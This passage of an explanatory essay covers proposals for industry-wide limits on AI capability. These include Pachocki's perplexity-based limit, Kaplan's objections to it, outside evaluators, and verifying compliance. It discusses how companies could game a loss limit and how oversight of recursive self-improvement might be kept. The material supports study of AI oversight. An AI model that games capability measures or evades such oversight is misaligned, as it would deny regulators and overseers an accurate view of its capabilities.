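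The company that would have to respond to the reading also owns it and much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and have them monitor the measures it now publishes. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and obtain METR's full report, and he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. Either approach would shorten the delay. A subpoena would also give the information to people who can order a response, which evaluators can't do.

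Outsiders had little reason to expect these results. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup. A government that used expert expectations to decide when to inspect the companies would have inspected too late, a problem that a fixed inspection schedule would have avoided.

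### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

Anthropic's threshold is a warning. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed something stronger. They called on AI companies to agree on a series of limits that no company would cross until its safeguards had caught up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested a way to measure these limits.

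Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large amount of text, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, the same as picking at random from eight options each time. Lower perplexity is better. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.0.

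Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly make use of the intelligence this produces. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because someone who can predict a text well can store it in less space by giving likely words short codes. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. The figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

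Under his proposal, companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a stated milestone. Companies would not need to forecast when they would reach a limit, because if progress were faster than expected, they would have to stop sooner.

Perplexity has an advantage over a cap on training compute, because better algorithms can get around the cap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reaction from Tenobrus of METR, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, since efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

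Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

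Loss misses much of what makes models capable because companies measure it after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss can therefore have vastly different capabilities. This matters for a takeoff because reasoning models, which depend on reinforcement learning, are one proposed explanation for the recent speedup.

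Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way without breaking the rule. The limit would then slow the part of training that everybody can measure and speed up reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

His remaining objection is that companies could easily game the measure. For example, perplexity depends on how a model's vocabulary divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100. If its vocabulary divides the passage into 50 tokens, the average loss is 2.0 and the perplexity is 7.4. If a different vocabulary divides it into 100 shorter tokens, the average falls to 1.0 and the perplexity to 2.7, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this problem, but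 companies would then have to keep the text out of their training data.

Pachocki's proposal already allows for measurements other than loss, so the two men disagree less about whether to have limits than about how much to rely on loss. A limit could apply as soon as any one of several measurements reached a set level, including scores on tests of finished models and the share of research that AI does. A company that moved its effort into reinforcement learning would then still reach the limit on another measurement. However, tests of finished models become less informative as scores approach the maximum, while loss can keep falling for much longer.

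Both companies have published their loss curves, but outsiders can't tell from these whether a company has trained a better model and left it out. Companies and governments that accept a limit would want to know that their rivals are keeping to it. Somebody would have to inspect the computers, and if the pace of progress doubles, there may be far too little time to find the inspectors and negotiate the agreements.
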